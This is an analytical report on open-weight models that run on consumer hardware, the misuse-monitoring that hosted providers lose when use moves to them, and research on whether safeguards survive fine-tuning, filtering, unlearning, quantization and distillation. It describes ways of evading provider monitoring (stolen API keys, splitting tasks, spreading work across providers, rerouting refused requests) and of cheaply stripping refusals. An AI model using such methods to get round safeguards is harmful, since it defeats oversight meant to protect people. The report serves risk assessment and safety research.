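Three models that fit on a good laptop or a single gaming card tie at 20 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). MiniCPM5, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, is a strong candidate for a more ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. It scores 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). The leading hosted model scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

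| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Approximate memory for weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5 | Laptop with 16 GB | 15 billion, 2.8 billion active | 8 GB | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Laptop with 32 GB | 26 billion, 3.1 billion active | 20 GB | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Gaming card with 24 GB | 27 billion | 15 GB | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | 33 billion | 19 GB | 20 |
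| GPT-6 Luna | Hosted | Not public | – | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hosted | Not public | – | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted | Not public | – | 65 |

The memory figures assume 4.5 bits per weight, except for Inkling 2 Mini, whose size comes from a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*). According to the same report, the model is meant for Apple computers with at least 32 GB. Compressed copies may score a little lower than the table shows. For instance, Artificial Analysis timed MiniCPM5 on OpenBMB's own servers, not on a laptop.

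A model's size is a poor guide to its quality. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) describes it as a slimmed-down model. It has 30 billion parameters, twice as many as MiniCPM5, but scores only 6.

The evidence for phones is weaker. PrismML's 3.9 GB version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B appears to be one of the most capable candidates, but its benchmark results come from PrismML itself. Models of 3 or 4 billion parameters fit more easily. MiniCPM5, at about 8 GB, is too big for most phones, so a phone model is unlikely to score as well as the laptop models.

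The gap between small and hosted models looks much wider on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index than on version 4.1.1. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave that model 52 points on version 4.1.1. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66 on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), so Qwen3.8 27B had nearly 80% of the leader's score. On version 5, Qwen3.8 27B's score fell to 20. Fable 5.1's score also fell, but was at least 50.

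There are two likely reasons. The new tests are harder, and stronger models have abilities that easier tests don't measure. Small models may also have gained more from tuning to the public questions in the old index. The scores alone don't show how much each reason contributed, but both suggest that the 2025 figure of 6 to 12 months understated the lag on difficult work.

Cheap hosted models also beat the best models that run on consumer hardware. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scores 28 at an average cost of $0.15 per task. Someone who only wants a capable, inexpensive model has little reason to run one at home. People who run models at home accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy, offline use or control.

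### The four-month lag of the largest open-weight models

The best open models are roughly a few months behind the best closed ones, but they are far too large to run on consumer hardware.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because an open model can count as having caught up while still scoring somewhat lower. The gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score higher than the older model. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since the start of 2023 at three months, while its consumer-hardware study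 from that summer found a lag of 6 to 12 months. The two studies used different tests, but a longer lag is expected on consumer hardware because models that fit on a gaming card are a small subset of open-weight models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a hosted model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177. Raschka adds that companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

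The measured lag of large open models also depends on the kind of test. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to its mostly private index, the best open model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at 6 to 7 months.

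That best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 32. Both outscore every home model in the table, but they need far more memory:

- **GLM-5.3** belongs to the same series as GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, according to the website Brain Drip. At that size, the weights would take up about 420 GB at 4.5 bits each, which means at least fourteen 32 GB gaming cards or one server with eight 80 GB data-centre processors.
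- **Kimi K3.1 Pro** is the successor to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At that size it would need nearly 1.6 terabytes, or about fifty gaming cards or three such servers.

Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 620 GB. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent this equipment by the hour.

More extreme compression could narrow the difference. If someone shrank a 744-billion-parameter model as much as PrismML shrank Qwen3.6 27B, it would take up about 107 GB. That would fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, though the model might no longer be worth using.

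### What small models still do badly

More than half of the new Artificial Analysis index consists of tasks in which a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line. Small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, that falls to about 0.6%.

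One part of the index consists of 70 scientific research tasks and gives credit only if the result passes every check. GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, completed 63% of them in October 2026. The best open-weight model then available for download completed 13%, and most of the others scored under 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 34%. Mozilla was more favourable in its September 2026 analysis of open models of any size, estimating that they can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can.

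Long tasks are also slow on consumer hardware. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens per index task. On a laptop that reads 120 GB of memory per second, a 4.5-bit version would need nearly four hours per task, not counting the slowdown as its cache grows. MiniCPM5 uses far fewer weights per token and writes about 84,000 tokens, so it could finish in about 18 minutes, though its result would be wrong more often. MiniCPM5 could write a 300-word email in about five seconds. Slow generation therefore hinders a long hacking attempt much more than a batch of fraudulent messages.

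Small models can use tools, but not always efficiently. 葉's report describes free software that adapts Inkling 2 Mini to a coding agent. In one evaluation, the software cut the number of tool calls by 27% to 39% with no significant effect on accuracy, so many of the original calls were probably unnecessary. Hobbyists can therefore improve a small model's performance without changing its weights. Small models can already complete simple projects. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the model built a flight simulator on a laptop with no internet connection.

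Factual recall is another weakness, since a smaller file has less room for facts. Artificial Analysis runs a test that rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones, so a negative score means a model's errors outweigh its correct answers. MiniCPM5 scores −2, Qwen3.8 27B −6 and K2 Horizon, a 36-billion-parameter model, −11. Claude Opus 5.5, a hosted model, scores 48. A user can make up for some of this by giving a local model documents or letting it search the web, but searches leave the user's machine, and the search company may log them.

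## What is lost when no provider can see the use

Someone who switches from a hosted model to a local one escapes the provider's monitoring. How much is lost depends partly on how effective that monitoring is, and providers' own accounts of its effectiveness are mixed.

### How a provider catches misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates most of them. In May 2026, somebody asked Claude for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers planned to alter the virus in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic did not claim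 that the researchers meant harm.

Monitoring begins with the account details of hosted users, who normally have to register, pay and connect from an internet address. These details can link a person to other evidence. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), for example, the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In the chikungunya case the account details were misleading. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and it hid their locations by sending their traffic through the United States. A local user needs no account. The hosting platform may have a record of the download, but it has none for someone who copies the file from a friend.

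The next safeguard is the classifier, a program that screens requests and answers. Anthropic also uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations, which can reveal patterns not visible in any single exchange. In this case, a classifier for hazardous biology blocked the request. On a local model, only the model's own training could have prevented an answer.

Human investigators then looked at the context. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further. The developer of a local model has nothing to investigate. Other people may still see the result. A funding agency would presumably have read this application whichever model helped write it.

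Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic. The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. The operator had to spend some time and effort getting around the ban, and no developer can impose even that on someone running a local model.

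Providers also share what they find with each other and with governments. Anthropic told other affected AI companies about the chikungunya platform. In another case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about a banned user who had returned, which helped Anthropic find an account that was producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50. The developer of an open-weight model has no such tips to give. Email companies, banks and social networks can still compare what reaches them, such as the web addresses in fraudulent messages.

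The last step is a public report, which lets outsiders learn how people misuse hosted models. Nobody can write an equivalent report about local models, because nobody holds the records.

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and could produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work but, as Anthropic acknowledged, had no effect on the finished system, which used local models. A national system like this probably needs servers, but a ban would also have no effect on a model running on a laptop.

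### Tracing, slowing and stopping a user

People who misuse hosted models often reveal what they are doing to the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian scam operation who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". When a model runs locally, investigators have only the evidence that reaches the outside world, though that is sometimes enough. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites partly because they shared hosting and published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which outside researchers could also have noticed. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

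Recovering the model itself may not settle who is responsible. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for a harm.

Rate limits also slow hosted users. Someone who wants large volumes of text has to open more accounts, which may attract attention. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, including at least 1,500 headlines. A local model is limited only by the speed of the machine. If a laptop can write a 300-word email in five seconds with MiniCPM5, it can write about 17,000 a day. The sender still has to get them past email providers' limits and spam filters.

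Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version of a downloadable model helps only if people choose to adopt it. A hospital has reason to install the new version, but a fraudster is better off keeping the old one, because any wording that gets past its refusals will keep working.

A provider has some control over which models people can use because it can retire them. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the company's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used one of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, and had to switch to another when the company retired it. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help. A local user can choose the most capable model that fits on the machine and keep it indefinitely.

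### Where central monitoring fails

Hosted monitoring also has serious gaps. One is the theft of API keys, the password-like strings that business customers use to connect their software to a hosted model. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. According to Anthropic, the hacker rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent this, because a stolen key is registered to the victim.

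Misuse can also look like ordinary work. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotes and draft tender documents. The requests were individually mundane but together helped get goods around European export controls. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable when the developer split the work into small web-development tasks.

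Some operators spread their work over several providers, so that none of them sees the whole scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that this was becoming more common. A network of more than 20 fake dating apps used Claude to chat with victims, a second company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. In two weeks of April 2026, the network used more than 4,700 fake personas to chat with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and that the deception wasn't visible within any single conversation.

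Skilled and persistent people already get around providers' monitoring, so local models remove less protection than they first appear to. Monitoring works best against people who use their own account, state their purpose openly and give up after a ban. These people gain the most freedom from a local model, if they can set one up.

Open-weight models are free, yet some criminals steal API keys and open dozens of accounts to use Claude. For demanding work, at least, they seem to value a better model more than secrecy.

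### Provider reports as evidence

Threat reports are the best public record of how people misuse language models, but they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. In a separate analysis, it studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned many others, but included only the accounts it had enough detail on. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers just two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

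A provider also sees only part of each scheme. OpenAI warns that much of its evidence on scams comes from what the scammers typed, including claims about their earnings that it could not verify. Providers have commercial interests too. In its September report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of open-weight models, who are its competitors, of copying Claude's abilities.

Nearly all the misuse in these reports involves hosted models, but that does not mean that people misuse hosted models more than local ones. Providers cannot see how local models are used, so the reports would look the same whether misuse of local models was rare or widespread.

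### The SentinelOne and Censys study

Researchers can observe one small part of self-hosted use directly. Many people run models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet can send it requests. The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, scanned for these exposed machines for 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, gives most of the results.

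| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Different machines found | 175,108, in 130 countries |
| Machines seen only once | 36% |
| Machines seen more than 100 times | 13%, or about 23,000 |
| Share of 4-bit formats among the quantizations seen | 72% |
| Most common model size | 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of machines |
| Machines offering tool use, such as running code | Over 48% |
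| Machines with standard "uncensored" instructions | At least 201 |

About 30% of the machines were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters article in Carrier Management. The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom as the other leading countries. Many machines were on home networks, but about a third belonged to the largest cloud companies. The researchers couldn't determine the type of network for nearly a fifth of the machines.

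Most of the models were compressed, medium-sized ones that suit consumer hardware. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, even though Alibaba and Google had already released successors to the last two by the end of April 2025. This fits the concern that many users won't install a corrected version. Nearly half the machines used the same 4-bit format, so SentinelLABS warned that a single security flaw in how such models handle text could affect a large share of them at once.

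The 201 machines with "uncensored" instructions, which tell a model to ignore its safeguards, make up about 0.1% of the total. This is a minimum, because the researchers could count only standard instructions that the software disclosed. The count can also miss models whose weights someone has altered, because they need no such instruction. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of these altered models exist.

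The researchers could read the operator's instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models they saw, with nothing known about the other three quarters. According to Carrier Management, the potential uses included hacking, harassment, violent content, theft of personal data, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. The instructions show what an operator set a model up to do, but not how often anyone used it or whether it caused harm.

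Exposed machines also create a risk because strangers can use them. A spammer could generate messages on someone else's computer while the owner pays for the electricity. If the machine is on a home connection and can use tools, an attack sent through it may look like ordinary household activity. SentinelLABS describes this as a possibility and does not report how often it happens.

The sample is a poor guide to local use in general. Ollama is private by default, so the scan could find only machines that people had opened to the internet, by mistake or to share them. People who want to hide what they are doing have good reason to keep their machines closed. The scan also missed other programs, such as llama.cpp, and every machine that was offline or behind a firewall, while including rented cloud servers, which aren't consumer hardware. Harmful use could be more or less common on private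 machines than in the sample, and the study can't show which.

### Other signs of local use

Some of the most specific evidence comes from people who use both hosted and local models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also pasted in other reports, which claimed that teams in one province had experimented with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag online but could not confirm the claim about the models.

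Other cases also suggest that some people who use hosted models use or plan to use local ones too. According to CyberScoop, a group that OpenAI banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how to set up the same work with DeepSeek, though the group may have meant DeepSeek's hosted service. A developer in China who used Claude to write targeting software for electronic warfare also ran a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic found that a Russian team was designing a drone swarm in which a small language model on board each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return. All these people were detected because they also used a hosted model, so someone who uses only local models would not appear in this kind of evidence.

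Download counts are easy to collect, but they don't show how many people use a model or whether a user is a hospital or a fraudster. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b don't represent 3 million people, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times, and whoever downloads it can pass it on to many others.

Published text sometimes contains traces of the model that wrote it, such as a stray refusal or a leftover instruction. Such traces helped researchers link CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, to self-hosted models. But a careful operator can delete them, and the text alone may not show where the model ran. OpenAI can trace text from its own models more reliably because it has the original outputs. It matched six posts on X, each from a different account, to a batch of seven that a Russian propaganda operation had generated with a single prompt. Deliberate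 labels cannot replace such records because, as Tse and colleagues point out, people can run open-weight models without the watermarks a hosted provider might add, and can remove labelling built into the weights.

Police who seize a computer may find the model file and any conversations the software saved. These can be strong evidence about one person. But police normally seize a computer because they already suspect its owner, so even a published count of these cases would be little help in estimating how many others go unnoticed.

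Researchers can also look at what people do with hosted models and consider whether a local model could do the same. Much of this use is undemanding. The Kenyan account mostly rewrote topics and talking points as tweets, and one group of scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, according to OpenAI. Models that fit on a laptop can probably do both well enough. The hacking campaigns in Anthropic's report, in which Claude worked for hours with little supervision, are much harder to reproduce with a local model. This comparison suggests which kinds of misuse could move to local models, but it doesn't show how much misuse has already moved.

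### The value of not being observed

Other lawful users besides hospitals have reason to want the privacy of a local model. A lawyer may want to summarise a client's papers, or a journalist to sort through a source's documents, without giving a copy to another company. In a country where the police track dissidents, a record of someone's questions can endanger them. Tse and colleagues include this privacy among the benefits of open weights, along with use in places without reliable internet.

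People who use a hosted model can't always tell where their words go. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic also says that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, sent Claude conversations containing the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. These are accusations by a competitor, but they describe a risk that someone running a model offline does not face.

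Monitoring also intrudes on innocent people even when it works as intended. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but the company had to examine them to find the few that might be worrying. It now argues that providers can offer advanced biological abilities safely only if they verify users and retain some data. These requirements may be justified for dangerous biology, but they give lawful researchers who need confidentiality another reason to prefer a local model.

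Local use is not always private either. The owners of the 175,108 exposed machines had, knowingly or not, made their models available to strangers, and SentinelLABS warns that a model connected to private documents could reveal them to anyone who asks. But owners can fix this exposure themselves.

A developer probably cannot detect misuse of local models without giving up the privacy they offer. It could add a feature that reports suspicious requests, but the feature would have to examine everyone's requests. Anyone planning a crime could remove it or use a different program, so it would mostly monitor people who were not misusing the model.

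## Which safeguards last after the weights are released

Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusal training. In late 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Other defences last longer, and the most durable ones limit what a model knows, so there is less to uncover once its refusals are gone.

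### Why refusals are easier to undo than ignorance

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves nearly all of the knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change underneath. Refusal also depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, according to research cited by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

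A model trained on filtered data has little hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the work required. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by how much training it takes to restore an ability.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

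O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the data. For the others, the researchers filtered out text related to biological threats. Their full filter had two steps:

1. **Keywords.** A language model drew up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 biology documents. If a training document contained fewer than two of these terms, it stayed in. About 92% of documents passed at this step.
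2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The researchers removed those above a threshold.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did. For the main training data, the researchers used only the keyword step, which removed 8.4% of documents, including a lot of harmless biology. On the last 50 billion tokens, they compared a strict keyword-only filter, which removed 9.4% of documents, with a weaker two-step filter, which removed 5%.

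The researchers tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can get 46% of these questions right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop.

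The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which resembles what a business might do for innocent reasons, did not restore the knowledge at all. The researchers also mixed false biology into the training data but found no convincing benefit.

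An attacker could overcome this resistance for a modest sum. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of processor time. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, and they note that some attackers may not know how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. The test questions and related documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think a good training set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Filtering is therefore a better defence against someone who has a computer but no expertise than against a trained biologist.

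### Later work on filtering

Removing a whole document because of one hazardous sentence wastes useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

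Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, a token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. A token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same training it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer can therefore use filtering and refusal training together.

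Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, again with medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
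|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratios are large, but the amounts of computation are tiny. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the largest figure in the table represents less than a minute of work for one data-centre processor. These models are much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* and contain little medical knowledge even without filtering, which leaves less to restore. It is still unknown whether the ratio keeps growing in models large enough to be useful.

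Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering by removing viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 for a model with 3 billion parameters. At the same price for processor time, the cost comes to about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and just over $1 for one with 150 million.

A developer may also want to keep the hazardous knowledge for trusted customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes GRAM, a training method that stores knowledge of chosen subjects in separate modules, so the developer could release the weights without them. GRAM matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it removed abilities far better than filtering did when only part of the hazardous text was labeled.

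### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well. A person who can find such a passage could also read it without a model, so the researchers expect the model to provide limited extra help when the information is easy to find. It may help more when it has to combine or explain many difficult documents.

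Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably remove a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not of narrow scientific topics, and that it can't durably remove general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing fraud because writing a persuasive begging letter requires no specialist knowledge that a developer could leave out of the training data.

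Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out of training because defenders need much of what attackers use. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain between the two models. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of what was removed.

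### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers must filter data before pretraining, and if they find a mistake, they may have to train the model again. Unlearning takes less compute. The developer trains the model normally, then trains it further to suppress a subject. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of that subject towards random values while keeping its representations of other subjects stable. Circuit breaking disrupts the internal processing of harmful material in a similar way. Tamper-resistant training also exposes the model to simulated attacks so that the suppression will survive real ones.

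The developers of these methods reported encouraging results. Circuit breaking suppressed unwanted knowledge well, and adding simulated attacks made it somewhat harder to undo. Tests by other researchers have been less favourable:

- **TAR**, a method of tamper-resistant training, struggled against fine-tuning in two outside studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite. It also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.
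- **RMU** took 13 times less text to undo than token filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of filtering, undoing both took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing the filtering alone.
- **Circuit breaking** quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on harmless encyclopedia text.

According to Casper, the best safeguards applied after pretraining usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. They may still be worth adding to a model trained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous passages that the researchers supplied, and filtering could not. No tested combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

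Distillation may make unlearning last longer. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, confirmed that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse ordinary unlearning. They then trained a new model from random weights to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model learned the wanted abilities but not the suppressed ones. Developers already use distillation to make small models, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand. But O'Brien and colleagues note that this work covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

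### Whether compression weakens refusals by accident

Developers normally test the original model, but many people download a compressed copy made by someone else. Several studies have checked whether these copies still refuse harmful requests, with conflicting results.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. Eleven were 4-bit copies made with the quantization methods GPTQ or AWQ. Seven of these refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the original models, although the quality of their text was stable or better. But the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in copies that used Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format.

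Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, also found that quantization weakened refusals, even at 8 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports much smaller changes. It reports almost no change for one model in which Chen and colleagues had found a large change. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of one model gave more harmful replies, another gave fewer, and the third did not change significantly.

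| Model | Compression | Measured change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Refusals fell by 68 points | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | Refusals fell by 23 points | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | No significant change | Kaya |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit plain rounding | Harmful requests fulfilled fell from 45% to 34.8% | Kaya |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit plain rounding | Harmful replies rose from 18% to 24.2% | Kaya |
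| Llama 2 7B | 4-bit AWQ | Harmful replies rose from 29.8% to 42.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 8-bit AWQ | Harmful replies rose from 29.8% to 39.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | 4-bit AWQ | Harmful replies rose from 9.4% to 17.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ | Safe answers rose from 92.9% to 93.7% | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | Safe answers fell from 83.3% to 78.7% | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* |

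The studies used different requests, so the rows are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues also used settings that make a model's choice of words more random, which already produced many harmful replies from the original Llama 2. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The last row's fall of 4.6 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of about 3 points. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that quantized versions of Qwen3-4B refused less often, but this result comes from only 300 samples and has no confidence intervals. Kaya found no significant change in a version of the same model.

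Another experiment by Kaya helps explain the disagreement. Kaya gave the models' weights errors as large as those from rounding, but in a shuffled or random pattern, and on average the models' refusals hardly changed. When Kaya halved the real rounding errors in Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the effect remained. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors, which differs between models and formats, so two studies of different 4-bit copies can reach opposite results and both be right.

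A copy that refuses more is not necessarily safer. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B also refused harmless requests more often when their wording resembled an attempt to get past safeguards. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, since none of those tested changed significantly, and advises testing every 4-bit copy against its original. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) likewise found no quantization method that was always best for 4-bit models.

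Pruning could also damage safeguards. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that pruning software removes weights that matter little to ordinary tasks, but some of these may be important for refusals. They stress that compression can also leave safety unchanged or improve it.

Whether safeguards survive distillation depends on the teacher model and the training examples. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of student models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to use distillation to make models safer in several languages, which instead made them less safe. The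 teacher failed only 3.1% of the time, but the students may have magnified its small flaws.

Developers can repair or avoid this damage. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation had made the small versions of DeepSeek-R1 less safe, but further safety training more than reversed the loss without noticeably harming their reasoning. In an example from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student model at first responded to a request for tools that collect email addresses by apologising and then naming some. After 500 steps of distillation from a safer teacher, it refused without naming any.

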